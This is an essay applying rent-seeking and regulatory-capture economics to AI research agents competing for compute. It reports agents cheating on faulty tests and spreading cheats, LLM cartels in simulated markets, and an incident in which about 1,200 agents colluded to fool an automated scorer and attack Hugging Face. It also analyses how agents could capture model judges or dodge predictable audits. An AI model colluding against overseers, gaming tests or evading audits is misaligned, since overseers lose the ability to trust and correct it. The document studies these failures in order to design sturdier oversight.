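No known experiment puts language models in an all-pay auction or in a Tullock contest for a single prize. The closest is in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), where agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a divisible resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. For an agent that cares only about its expected gain, this is equivalent to Tullock's contest with r = 1.

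The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When they were told to maximise their profit in the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, as the theory predicts. In another version, two agents played ten rounds and were told that both would profit if they cut their bids together. The resource was worth 2, so each agent's equilibrium bid was 0.5. One agent soon cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. If both bid 0.1, total spending is 10 percent of the resource's value, compared with 50 percent at equilibrium.

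The prompt came close to proposing this deal and included an instruction to punish a rival who took advantage, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents would cooperate unprompted. Cooperation was also fragile, and failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of all bids. In a related game about how much firms should produce, an agent began to stop cooperating in round nine, and cooperation ended in the final round. It also broke down when one agent had much more to gain than the other.

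Seemingly minor changes to a prompt can also affect how hard agents compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran auctions with two bidders in which only the winner paid. With one version of the prompt, the bidders bid low and earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value. With another, they bid close to the full value and earned 0.6 percent.

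Some agents make deals that nobody suggested. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes simulated markets in which three buyers and three sellers could exchange messages. Agents had instructions to maximise their profit, but no stated purpose for the messages. Agents from all 13 models formed cartels in some games. Depending on the model, a language model judge rated 19 to 75 percent of games as strongly collusive. In some games where sellers could not message each other, they made private deals with buyers instead.

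These rates depend on a single judge, OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the players. The prompt said that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less cautious. Even so, some sellers took turns getting the best trades, and research agents that want GPU-hours could do the same with a weekly prize that only one of them can win.

### How cheating spreads between agents

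Agents can also stop acting independently without any agreement among them. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and required agents to report tasks they could not complete. The 17 experiments varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

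When these copies worked alone, 7 percent cheated. After they saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

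Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three rounds after cheating first spread, the share of cheaters had risen from 11 to 30 percent. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 percent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat.

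In a separate experiment with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated when warned before any check had ruled on the cheat, compared with 82 percent when warned after a check had accepted it. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's agents were teammates, and none lost anything when another passed. In a contest, an agent that found a new trick would do better to hide it. Rivals could still learn the trick if, for example, the scheduler published the winning proposals. But in Tullock's contest, total spending is unchanged when every agent has the trick, so copying does not reduce waste, which falls only if agents hold back from competing.

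### The 1,200 agents that worked together

In July 2026, the 1,200 OpenAI agents that Törnberg describes were taking a test of whether models could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, and the agents communicated through a shared internal service. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the group's work was aimed at fooling or tampering with the automated scorer.

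Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This fits the prediction that agents turn to influence where honest work earns least. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training. It believes they developed the habit because they were trained to work together through an official tool.

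Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Many had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out, and some volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent that had proposed such experiments dropped its own because the risk to its task seemed too high.

One agent's pass took nothing from another, so the agents were not competing for a prize. About 95 percent of them were also copies of a single unreleased model. The incident therefore shows that agents can combine against an evaluator when their interests don't conflict, but not that they would give up a prize only one of them could win.

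Their cooperation was also wasteful. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce passing answers. According to METR, the real scorer would have accepted them, but the agents wrongly believed that it also checked how the answers were obtained. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to disguise how they had got them.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a reason why copies might not behave like separate competitors. In its example, the environment rewards one action 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, and only copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A single copy is most likely to reproduce if it chooses the first action. But if every copy did that, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded the second. The population grows fastest when 80 percent of copies choose the first action and 20 percent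 choose the second.

Selection can therefore favour what helps the whole group of copies over what helps each one. A developer who keeps or discards a model based on its copies' combined results might similarly select for cooperation. However, Brennan and colleagues do not study contests, and they say the OpenAI incident does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

### What cooperation does to waste and capture

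Suppose ten equally matched agents compete each week for the scheduler's 1,000 GPU-hours. With r = 1, they spend a total of 900 hours on influence, and each expects a net gain of only 10. If they instead agree to spend nothing and the scheduler picks one of them at random, each expects to gain 100. Their combined gain rises from 100 hours a week to 1,000.

Agents with separate interests would find this agreement hard to keep. If nine spend nothing, the tenth can win the whole award by spending a few minutes. Suppose the others then notice and go back to competing for good. With n agents and a prize worth V, each agent can choose between

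- keeping the agreement, which earns V/n every week
- breaking it, which earns almost V once and V/n² every week after that

An agent benefits from keeping the agreement if the chance that the award continues for another week is at least n/(n + 1), which is 67 percent for two agents and 91 percent for ten. So the award must last at least three weeks on average with two agents, or 11 weeks with ten. Larger groups of independent agents therefore find it harder to cooperate. Cooperation is harder still if agents can't see who broke the agreement, which may be why it failed when Yao and colleagues' agents saw only total bids.

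Copies that care only about their combined result have no reason to outspend each other. If the ten agents are five copies each of two models, and each set of copies acts as one, the contest has only two competitors, and they spend 500 hours in total instead of 900. If all ten are copies with a shared goal, spending on the contest falls to almost nothing.

A truce in which agents stop polishing their proposals need not harm the overseer, and may even help the judge choose better. It becomes harmful when agents use it to control the judge's decision. They could take turns winning, with the others submitting deliberately weak proposals, or support each other's false results. The overseer could then no longer check one agent against another, which is the main benefit of having several.

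Agents that cooperate can also try to enlarge the award. Suppose 100 hours of persuasion would convince the overseer to raise it from 1,000 hours to 1,500 for no good reason. No competing agent would spend those 100 hours, because competition would use up most of the increase, and each agent's expected gain would rise only from 10 hours to 15. Agents that have stopped competing would together spend 100 hours to gain 500. Stigler's compact industries had the same advantage over a scattered public.

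| Ten agents, GPU-hours per week | Spent competing | Spent on joint persuasion | Award | Agents' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Truce | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alliance against the overseer | 0 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

Dissipation falls from 90 percent in the first row to about 7 percent in the last, while the overseer gives away 500 more hours every week.

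## How to design awards and overseers that resist influence

Agents try to influence an overseer, whether competing or cooperating, because the overseer can decide what they receive. A developer can make influence less worthwhile by making less depend on that decision or by making the overseer harder to sway. Both remedies have a drawback, usually that the award makes less use of what the overseer knows.

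### When discretion is worth its cost

Companies have the same problem with their own staff. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), define influence costs as the losses from people inside an organisation trying to sway its decisions for their own benefit. They include the time people spend on influence, the bad decisions that follow, and the inefficiency caused by rules the organisation adopts to protect itself. For example, candidates for promotion may polish their credentials instead of doing their current jobs, and a firm that responds by promoting on seniority may end up with a less able manager. Milgrom and Roberts think economists were wrong to blame rent-seeking on government alone, because any central authority creates opportunities for it.

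Managers can't just ignore attempts at influence, because the people a decision affects often know the most about it. The US Congress relies on the armed forces for information about military spending, and it can't separate real security needs from rivalry between the services and officers' ambitions. A promise to ignore influence is also hard to keep. A firm may announce that it will promote its most productive worker, but when it chooses, it will want the one who looks best qualified, so workers who foresee this will spend their time on qualifications.

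Seeing through the influence doesn't stop it either. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, describes two managers who want different decisions, one of whom decides using a signal that the other can push in a favourable direction. The decider expects this and subtracts the push, so the decisions are no worse. But the other manager still has to push, because the decider would otherwise correct for a push that never happened. A model judge that marks every proposal down for expected flattery would give even an honest agent the same reason to flatter.

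In Powell's model, the amount of influence is

- N × α × Δ × φ

where N is the number of decisions the manager doesn't control, α is how much the manager cares about them, Δ is how far apart the two managers' preferences are, and φ is the weight the decider puts on the signal. The cost of influence rises with its square. Cutting φ from 75 to 50 percent therefore reduces influence by a third and its cost by 56 percent. If 75 percent was the most accurate weight, the average squared error rises by a third. A developer might accept that trade, and trust written proposals less than accuracy alone would recommend.

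Milgrom and Roberts build on a result that Milgrom published in 1988 about where to limit managers' discretion. Employment contracts usually don't compensate workers for decisions that managers make later, and changing jobs is costly, so workers waste time trying to influence those decisions. An organisation should therefore limit discretion most where a decision matters a lot to the people affected but little to the organisation.

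Suppose two equally good research agents both want to go first in a queue, and going first is worth 100 GPU-hours to each. If a judge decides, and the contest works like a raffle (r = 1), the agents will use a total of 50 GPU-hours trying to influence the judge. A coin toss would serve the developer equally well without using any of those GPU-hours.

The choice is harder when the agents differ. If a judge picks the better of two agents with probability q, and picking the better one is worth D more to the developer, then the judge's advantage over a coin toss is

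- (q − ½) × D

Suppose two agents competing for 1,000 GPU-hours spend a total of 500 hours on influence. If the judge picks the better agent 80 percent of the time, its advantage over a random choice makes up for those 500 hours only when D, the extra research the better agent would produce with the award, is worth more than about 1,670 hours. The better agent would have to get far more out of the same 1,000 hours than its rival.

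### Four ways to change the award

With ten agents and r = 1, the agents spend a total of 900 GPU-hours trying to influence the scheduler's weekly award of 1,000. The simplest remedy is to shrink the prize, because spending is a fixed share of it. If the scheduler gives each agent 50 hours and lets the judge award only the other 500, spending falls to 450. Milgrom and Roberts explain legal limits on damages the same way, as leaving litigants less to fight over. But under this split no agent can receive more than 550 hours, so a project that needs 1,000 can't run. Dividing the award into ten separate contests of 100 hours wouldn't help, because the agents would together spend 90 hours on each, or 900 in total.

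The scheduler could also admit fewer entrants. If it draws two of the ten agents at random before anyone writes a proposal, those two spend 500 hours. But the best agent then gets to compete in only one week out of five. If the judge chose the two finalists instead, all ten agents would compete to be chosen. Small groups of agents can also sustain collusion more easily.

Fixed rules can remove the contest. The scheduler could ignore the proposals and either rotate the award or divide the hours equally. This works only if agents can't affect what the rule depends on. The firms Krueger described built idle factories because licenses were allocated by capacity. Similarly, if every agent received an equal share, an operator could get more hours by registering more copies. A fixed rule also gives up whatever the judge could have learned from this week's proposals.

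Some organisations use fixed rules but allow limited appeals. In 1980, De Beers' selling organisation supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world diamond market. It made up a box of rough stones for each buyer at a non-negotiable price. Buyers could point out a stone in the wrong category, but those who refused a box lost their invitation to future sales. Milgrom and Roberts use this case to show how a seller can avoid bargaining in which both sides examine every stone to argue about the price. A scheduler could similarly let agents appeal against factual errors but not against the judge's opinion of their ideas.

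The remaining choice is a partial lottery, in which the judge decides half of the awards and a random draw decides the rest. Influencing the judge then gains an agent only half as much on average, so the ten agents spend 450 hours on it instead of 900. Each agent's expected net gain rises from 10 hours to 55. The drawback is that half of the awards are made without regard to merit. If the judge picks the best agent 40 percent of the time and the draw picks it 10 percent of the time, the best agent wins 25 percent of the awards.

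A partial lottery also limits the damage from capture. An agent that completely controlled the judge would win 55 percent of the awards instead of all of them. The scheduler can also announce in advance which weeks it will decide by lot. The agents then spend 900 hours in each judged week and none in the lottery weeks. The average is still 450 hours, but they don't have to write proposals that nobody will judge.

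| How the scheduler awards 1,000 GPU-hours | Spent on influence | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The judge picks one of ten agents | 900 | Nothing further |
| Each agent gets 50 hours and the judge awards 500 | 450 | Projects that need more than 550 hours |
| The judge picks one of two agents drawn at random | 500 | Any chance of funding the other eight that week |
| The judge decides half of the awards and chance the rest | 450 | Merit, in half of the awards |
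| The agents take turns | 0 | Everything the proposals could reveal |

Whether a lottery is worthwhile depends on how well the judge picks winners. Suppose an hour of an agent's own research and an awarded hour won by a random agent are each worth 1. A half lottery saves 450 hours that agents would have spent on influence, but it allocates 500 hours at random that the judge would otherwise have allocated. It is therefore worthwhile unless the judge's winners get more than 1.9 times as much out of each hour as random winners do.

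By this calculation, the best choice is either a full lottery or none, because the savings and the losses both grow in proportion to the share of awards decided by chance. A developer would need another reason to stop at half, such as being unsure how good the judge is or wanting agents to keep some reason to improve their proposals.

A lottery also weakens the reward for good research. In the two-activity model, if the same judge rewards both research and influence, halving the award halves both *a* and *b*, so agents divide their time as before. The half lottery saves 450 hours only because the scheduler's agents have worthwhile research of their own to return to. An agent that cares only about winning awards may have no better use for its time.

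### Keeping to the rule

A developer who has announced a lottery may want to overrule it when a brilliant proposal loses. If agents expect that, they will keep polishing proposals, hoping for an exception.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the difficulty with Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. But Houston paid its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive said the conglomerate had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts think the likeliest explanation is that Tenneco's executives intervened too much, either because they misjudged the situation or because employees elsewhere wanted Houston's pay. This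 is a single case and the explanation is partly guesswork, but it shows why a promise not to intervene means little from someone who can still do so.

A scheduler can follow a rule more reliably than a manager can, because it runs whatever code it has. But whoever can edit the code still has discretion. The developer can limit that discretion by holding the draw before anyone reads the proposals and by delaying any rule change until a later round.

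Separate budgets are another way to limit discretion. Some universities require each school to fund itself from its own revenue, so schools have less to gain from complaining to the central administration that another school has more. But the university then cannot move money to where it would do the most good. Similarly, a developer who gave each research group a fixed share of the cluster could not give more to a group that made a breakthrough and needed it.

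Companies that use rigid rules tend to perform worse, but Powell shows that the rules may not be the cause. Complex decisions may be more open to influence, so organisations that face them adopt rigid rules and would do even worse without them. A developer can separate the effect of the rules from that of the decisions by running the same agents under both rigid and flexible rules.

### Supervisors who can hide evidence

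Changing the award reduces what agents can gain from influence, but someone still has to judge their work. Jean Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which preceded his 1986 article, analyses what happens when that person can make a deal with the agent. It describes a factory where a supervisor inspects a sample of the pieces that a worker makes and tells the owner how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces have arrived.

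If the owner can observe every payment between the supervisor and the worker, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can pay the worker according to the report.

But if the supervisor and worker can secretly pay each other, they can choose whichever report earns them the most money together and split it, whatever the owner offers for a good report. In this example, the supervisor's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better without a supervisor. Tirole notes that this extreme result disappears if the owner can later observe something related to true quality, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on it. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* shows that a supervisor can be worth employing even when nobody can verify its information and all three parties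 can collude.

The owner's position is also better if the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) uses this assumption to model a regulated monopoly. The firm knows whether its costs are naturally low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost firm can pass as a high-cost one and keep the difference. A regulatory agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs, which it can show to Congress or conceal.

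The firm would pay anything up to its rent for the agency's silence. But a bribe is usually worth less to the agency than it costs the firm, because it has to take an awkward form or carries legal risk. If the agency receives $1 for every $(1 + λ) that the firm gives up, then silence can be worth no more to the agency than

- the firm's stake ÷ (1 + λ)

Congress can therefore prevent the deal by paying the agency at least that much to report proof. Suppose a research agent would lose 300 GPU-hours if its overseer revealed that it had faked a pilot experiment, and λ is 0.5. The agent can offer the overseer a benefit worth at most 200 hours, so the developer has to make reporting the evidence worth at least that much to the overseer. If the developer halves what the agent stands to lose, the reward for reporting only has to be worth 100 hours.

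Laffont and Tirole conclude that the main response to possible capture is to reduce what the firm has at stake. Suppose a low-cost firm can produce for $60 million what a high-cost firm produces for $100 million. Under a fixed price of $100 million, the low-cost firm earns $40 million by concealing its costs. If Congress pays the actual costs plus a quarter of any saving below $100 million, the firm earns only $10 million, so it has less reason to bribe anyone but also less reason to cut costs. The abstract of the published article, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), attributes these weaker incentives to the threat that the agency will protect producers.

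An interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, because the agency can conceal proof but can't invent it. Pressure from several groups may add up instead of cancelling out, so a developer shouldn't assume that rival agents lobbying the same overseer will keep that overseer honest.

An agent may also try to prevent evidence from being gathered. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. The remedy is to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and its pay for an empty one. They find that the principal can ignore the problem when supervision is cheap and likely to uncover evidence. Widening the gap is risky if the overseer can fabricate evidence, because the overseer can then profit from accusing honest agents.

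Laffont and Tirole expect most of the harm from collusion to come from the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. Those rules would weaken a firm's incentives even if no official ever took a bribe, so a lack of visible bribery doesn't prove that collusion is harmless.

### What the evidence on regulators supports

These theories describe what could happen, but there is much less evidence on how often it does. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own workshops, and the foremen sided with their employees most of the time. Such case studies show that supervisors sometimes protect the people they supervise, but not how common this is or how much harm it does.

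Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. Moss and Carpenter cite his review on the weakness of the early evidence, and conclude that newer research no longer supports the view that powerful firms inevitably control their regulators. Capture varies in degree and kind. Moss and Carpenter also complain, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, that most people who allege capture don't rigorously try to establish what caused the regulator's decisions. Their definition requires regulation to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, so one generous ruling is not enough.

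The best-known suspected source of capture is the revolving door, through which officials move between government and the firms they regulate. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too firmly may damage his chances of a second career. This kind of influence needs no explicit agreement, because an official only has to notice which former colleagues received job offers.

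But the revolving door can also bring expertise into government. The prospect of a well-paid job later may attract able people to public service and give them a reason to demonstrate their competence. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that restricting later employment has a drawback because people with industry expertise are scarce. Reiss (2012) argues that cooperation between regulators and industry can improve compliance and help regulators avoid unintended harm, so researchers should ask when close relationships help instead of condemning them all. Chicago Booth notes that critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to measure its effects.

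A lenient decision by a former industry employee may therefore come from favouritism or from better knowledge. Similarly, a judge from an agent's own model family might score the agent's proposals highly because it has similar preferences or because it can evaluate the method better. A developer can check which explanation is right by repeating some of the experiments that only the related judge approved. If their results hold up as often as the results of experiments that unrelated judges approved, the related judge is probably identifying sound proposals that the others reject.

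### When the overseer is a model

An agent must have something to offer an overseer to make a deal with it. A model judge with fixed parameters and no memory has no wage or future career, so an agent can't reward it after the decision. The judge might still favour the agent for other reasons.

An AI judge might share the agent's goal, especially if the two are copies of one model, and then it would favour the agent without being offered anything in return. Agents that judge each other's work could trade high scores, as long as they can recognise each other and remember past exchanges. The developer may also train the judge on something that agents control. For example, if a judge loses reward whenever an agent appeals against its score, agents that appeal against every low score and no high ones will train it to be lenient. Laffont and Tirole describe a human version of this, in which an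 industry rewards a regulatory agency by not criticising it in public.

These possibilities call for different remedies, and the most obvious is to use separate evaluators. Suppose a proposal needs approval from two evaluators, and a misleading proposal fools each of them 20 percent of the time. It fools both only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20 percent if they have exactly the same blind spots. Adding the second evaluator also means rejecting more good work. If each approves 90 percent of good proposals, and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 81 percent.

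Judges from other model families are more likely to make independent mistakes, but their mistakes may still overlap because developers train many models on similar data. The small advantage that Wang and colleagues found for related models would rarely decide an award. A stronger reason to use another family is that copies of one model may cooperate, as the OpenAI agents did.

Tirole recommends short relationships between supervisors and agents because long ones help to enforce secret deals. He uses this to explain why organisations hire consultants and why some governments move civil servants between posts. When judges have no memory, the purpose of rotating them is instead to make tricks less reusable. If a phrase works on only one of four judges, and the scheduler picks a judge at random each week, the phrase works only a quarter of the time on average. The agent will then look for phrases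 that work on all four. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare between weeks and gives each judge less chance to learn a field in depth.

Limits on communication can also help. Research City already keeps applicants and judges from exchanging messages. But a judge then can't ask about an unclear experiment, and agents may still find another channel, as some sellers did in the simulated markets.

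Finally, a developer can make the judge's reward depend on something the agent can't arrange. In Tirole's factory example, the supervisor becomes useful again once the owner can observe a sign of true quality. During training, the developer could reward the judge when its scores predict the results of repeated experiments. This uses computing time, and it works poorly for research whose value takes years to appear.

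### Overseers that profit from the contest

Agents might corrupt an overseer, but an overseer can also create or enlarge a contest for its own benefit. In 1987, the legal scholar Fred McChesney described "rent extraction", in which politicians threaten an industry with new regulation and then accept its support in return for leaving it alone. The threat works best against firms that have already made investments they can't move. That year, Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz also pointed out that regulators who seek rents themselves will choose how large a rent to offer.

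Suppose agents use GPU-hours to buy preliminary scores from whoever operates the judge, and the operator keeps a tenth of everything they spend on influence. The operator earns 90 hours a week when the judge decides every award, but only 45 under a half lottery. Doubling the award to 2,000 hours doubles the operator's income under the judged contest. The operator therefore has good reason to oppose every remedy in the table above, and to recommend bigger awards and more complicated criteria.

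An overseer who can interrupt work in progress could also extract concessions from the agent. An agent 900 hours into a 1,000-hour experiment would give up a great deal to avoid a pause. Setting the conditions for a pause before the experiment starts would protect the agent, but the developer also needs to be able to stop dangerous work.

The general safeguard is to prevent the judge and the people who run it from setting the size of the award or earning more when agents compete harder. This already matters for human evaluators and companies that sell evaluations. Whether a model judge would learn to enlarge its own role is an open question and probably depends on what its developer rewards.

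### Two proposals for institutional alignment

Two lines of work from 2026 apply institutional economics to AI on a larger scale. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares training on human feedback to a city without property rights, where police must supervise every transaction. He proposes building the rules into the AI system. Designers would divide it into five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) that compete for computing resources based on their performance. The aim is to make good behaviour each module's best strategy.

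In Chai's main example, the system could satisfy a user with a plausible but made-up answer. The knowledge module detects that the answer contradicts its stored facts and penalizes the module that helped to produce it. The rules module adds a second penalty, so making up an answer leaves that module worse off than honest work would. Humans would still choose the modules, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch for signs of trouble, such as a module whose share of resources keeps growing although its performance doesn't improve. Chai treats this as a warning of rent-seeking.

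The proposal moves the measurement problem inside the system without solving it. The knowledge module might not flag an invented town, because the town need not contradict any stored fact. Chai's warning sign also fails in the worst case, because a module that had learned to inflate its measured performance would appear to deserve its growing share. Modules that compete for resources may also gain from influence, just as separate agents do.

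Chai acknowledges that designers have biases and interests, that the modules might settle on bland answers that offend nobody, and that the system would always need human supervision. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It offers a useful list of things to monitor, but no evidence that the architecture would make a system more honest.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour once agents pursue goals of their own or drift into collusion. They propose governing agents from outside the model with a governance graph, a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors apply rewards and sanctions while the agents work, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice. This paper is also theoretical.

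A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the idea in simulated Cournot markets, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce and agents can collude by dividing the products between them. The paper compared agents under no governance, agents whose prompt prohibited collusion, and agents under published rules that the system enforced as they traded. A log that nobody could alter recorded what happened. Agents colluded less under the enforced rules than under either alternative.

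That result is evidence that enforcing a rule works better than only stating it, which fits Kouremetis's finding that some models cheated more after being told not to. It is weaker evidence that institutions can prevent capture, because collusion in a Cournot market is easier to check independently. The quantities each firm produces show how the firms have divided the market, so an enforcer can detect collusion without relying on their own accounts, whereas a judge of research proposals has to read arguments that agents wrote to persuade it. A closer test would give agents unrestricted access to a model judge that can sanction them, then check its rulings against experiments the agents couldn't influence.

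## How to set audits and penalties

Repeating an agent's experiment is a good way to check it, but it can take as much compute as the original, so a scheduler with 1,000 GPU-hours to award each week can audit only some of the proposals it receives. It has to decide how often to audit and how much to take from an agent that made a false claim.

### The smallest fine that deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in 1968. As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), he treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from misconduct against the chance and severity of punishment. Suppose a false claim about a pilot experiment gains an agent G hours, and an audit cancels that gain and adds a fine F. If the scheduler audits a share p of proposals, lying doesn't pay when

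- F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

| Audit rate | Smallest fine for a false claim worth 100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4,900 |
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 50% | 100 |

At a 5 percent audit rate, an agent that lies keeps its 100 hours 19 times out of 20, so the fine has to cancel the gain from 19 successful lies, which is 1,900 hours. This assumes that every audit finds the lie. If audits find only half of them, a 5 percent rate works like a 2.5 percent rate and the fine has to be 3,900 hours.

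Under the formula, a higher fine allows fewer audits, but an agent can't lose more hours than it has, and a fine of 1,900 hours is nearly twice the whole weekly award. The scheduler could instead exclude a dishonest agent from future awards. The agent would then lose only what it expected to gain from them, which is 10 hours a week when ten equal agents compete and r = 1. Exclusion would have to last 190 weeks to match the fine. If a lottery decided half of the awards, each agent would expect to gain 55 hours a week, and 35 weeks would be enough. Exclusion is a weak penalty for an agent that its operator can easily replace.

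Large fines also do more harm when auditors make mistakes. If auditors examine 5 percent of proposals and wrongly condemn 2 percent of the honest ones they examine, an agent loses 1,900 hours on one in every 1,000 honest proposals. That averages 1.9 hours per honest proposal, almost a fifth of what an agent expects to gain by competing.

### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

During training, a fine is just a deduction from the reward, so the agent can't run out of money to pay it. Wang and colleagues used this to compare frequent small fines with rare large ones, training their Qwen language model against a Qwen reward model. Answers that escaped an audit kept their proxy reward. An audited answer instead received

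- gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ)

where τ is a tolerance that 90 percent of the starting model's answers met. The researchers audited 2, 5 or 20 percent of answers and set F at 50, 20 or 5, so that p × F was always 1. For one extra unit of rent, Becker's formula gives minimum fines of 49, 19 and 4. All three fines were therefore just large enough to make further rent above the tolerance unprofitable.

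The audits fed gold reward into training, so two Gemma judges assessed the results by comparing each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's.

| Training condition | Answers audited | Judges preferred the trained model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
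| Random audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Penalty for length | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Across the three audit rates with equal expected fines, each tenfold increase in the rate raised the judges' preference by about 4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the gain came from raising the rate from 2 to 5 percent. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent quadrupled the number of audits and added half a point. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only three runs at each rate.

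Wang and colleagues think rare large fines did badly partly because the training algorithm rates each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. A 2 percent audit rate covers only about ten of the 512 answers in each training step. A heavily fined answer scores far below the others for its prompt, so a few fined answers dominate the update. The largest shortfall was 28.7 at this rate, compared with 7.5 at a 20 percent rate and 1.3 without audits. The researchers did not rescale rewards within each group, which would have limited these extremes, so rare large fines might do less badly under other training methods.

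Another possible reason is that the total penalties were not equal. An audit cancels the answer's rent as well as imposing a fine, and auditing 20 percent of answers cancels rent ten times as often as auditing 2 percent. To check this, the researchers audited 5 percent of answers without imposing a fine. This raised the judges' preference by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points for the same audits with a fine, so most of the gain at that rate came from the fine. They did not repeat the check at 20 percent, where cancellation would matter more.

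The rarest audits also halved the capture index, but the judges rated the answers as barely better. The index depends on the same gold reward that the audits used, so training could lower the index without improving the answers.

Two common remedies did worse than no audits. A length penalty kept answers close to their original length in short pilot runs, but by the end of the full run answers had shrunk to 152 tokens. Using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward made answers grow to 728 tokens. Neither remedy dealt with the specific features that the reward models overrated.

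### Audits that an agent can predict

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, auditing suspicious answers improved results about as much per audit as auditing random ones. Their targeted audits checked an answer whenever the Qwen reward model gave it a much higher score than a reward model from another family did. These audits achieved the best result of any partial audit, but they required more audits than planned. The researchers chose a threshold that would select 5 percent of the starting model's answers, but it selected 8.2 percent as training widened the disagreement between the two reward models. For every thousand audits, the judges' preference rose by 0.28 points with random audits and 0.26 with targeted ones.

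A threshold also gives an agent a reason to stay just below it. Economists see similar behavior in tax data, where reported incomes cluster around the point at which the tax rate changes, a pattern they call bunching. Under targeted audits, Wang and colleagues found 3.7 percent more answers than expected just below the audit threshold. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess in the same range was 0.1 percent. This evidence is weak because the interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes zero. The rise in the audit rate also shows that the model was not escaping audits on a large scale.

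Random audits can fail too if an agent finds out that one is coming. According to *Blindfold* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden show in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own payoff only if the agent can't learn before it acts whether it will be checked.

Suppose the scheduler audits 20 percent of proposals. If an agent knew which proposals would be audited, it would lie only in the other 80 percent and gain 80 hours per proposal on average. No fine could deter it, because its lies would never be audited.

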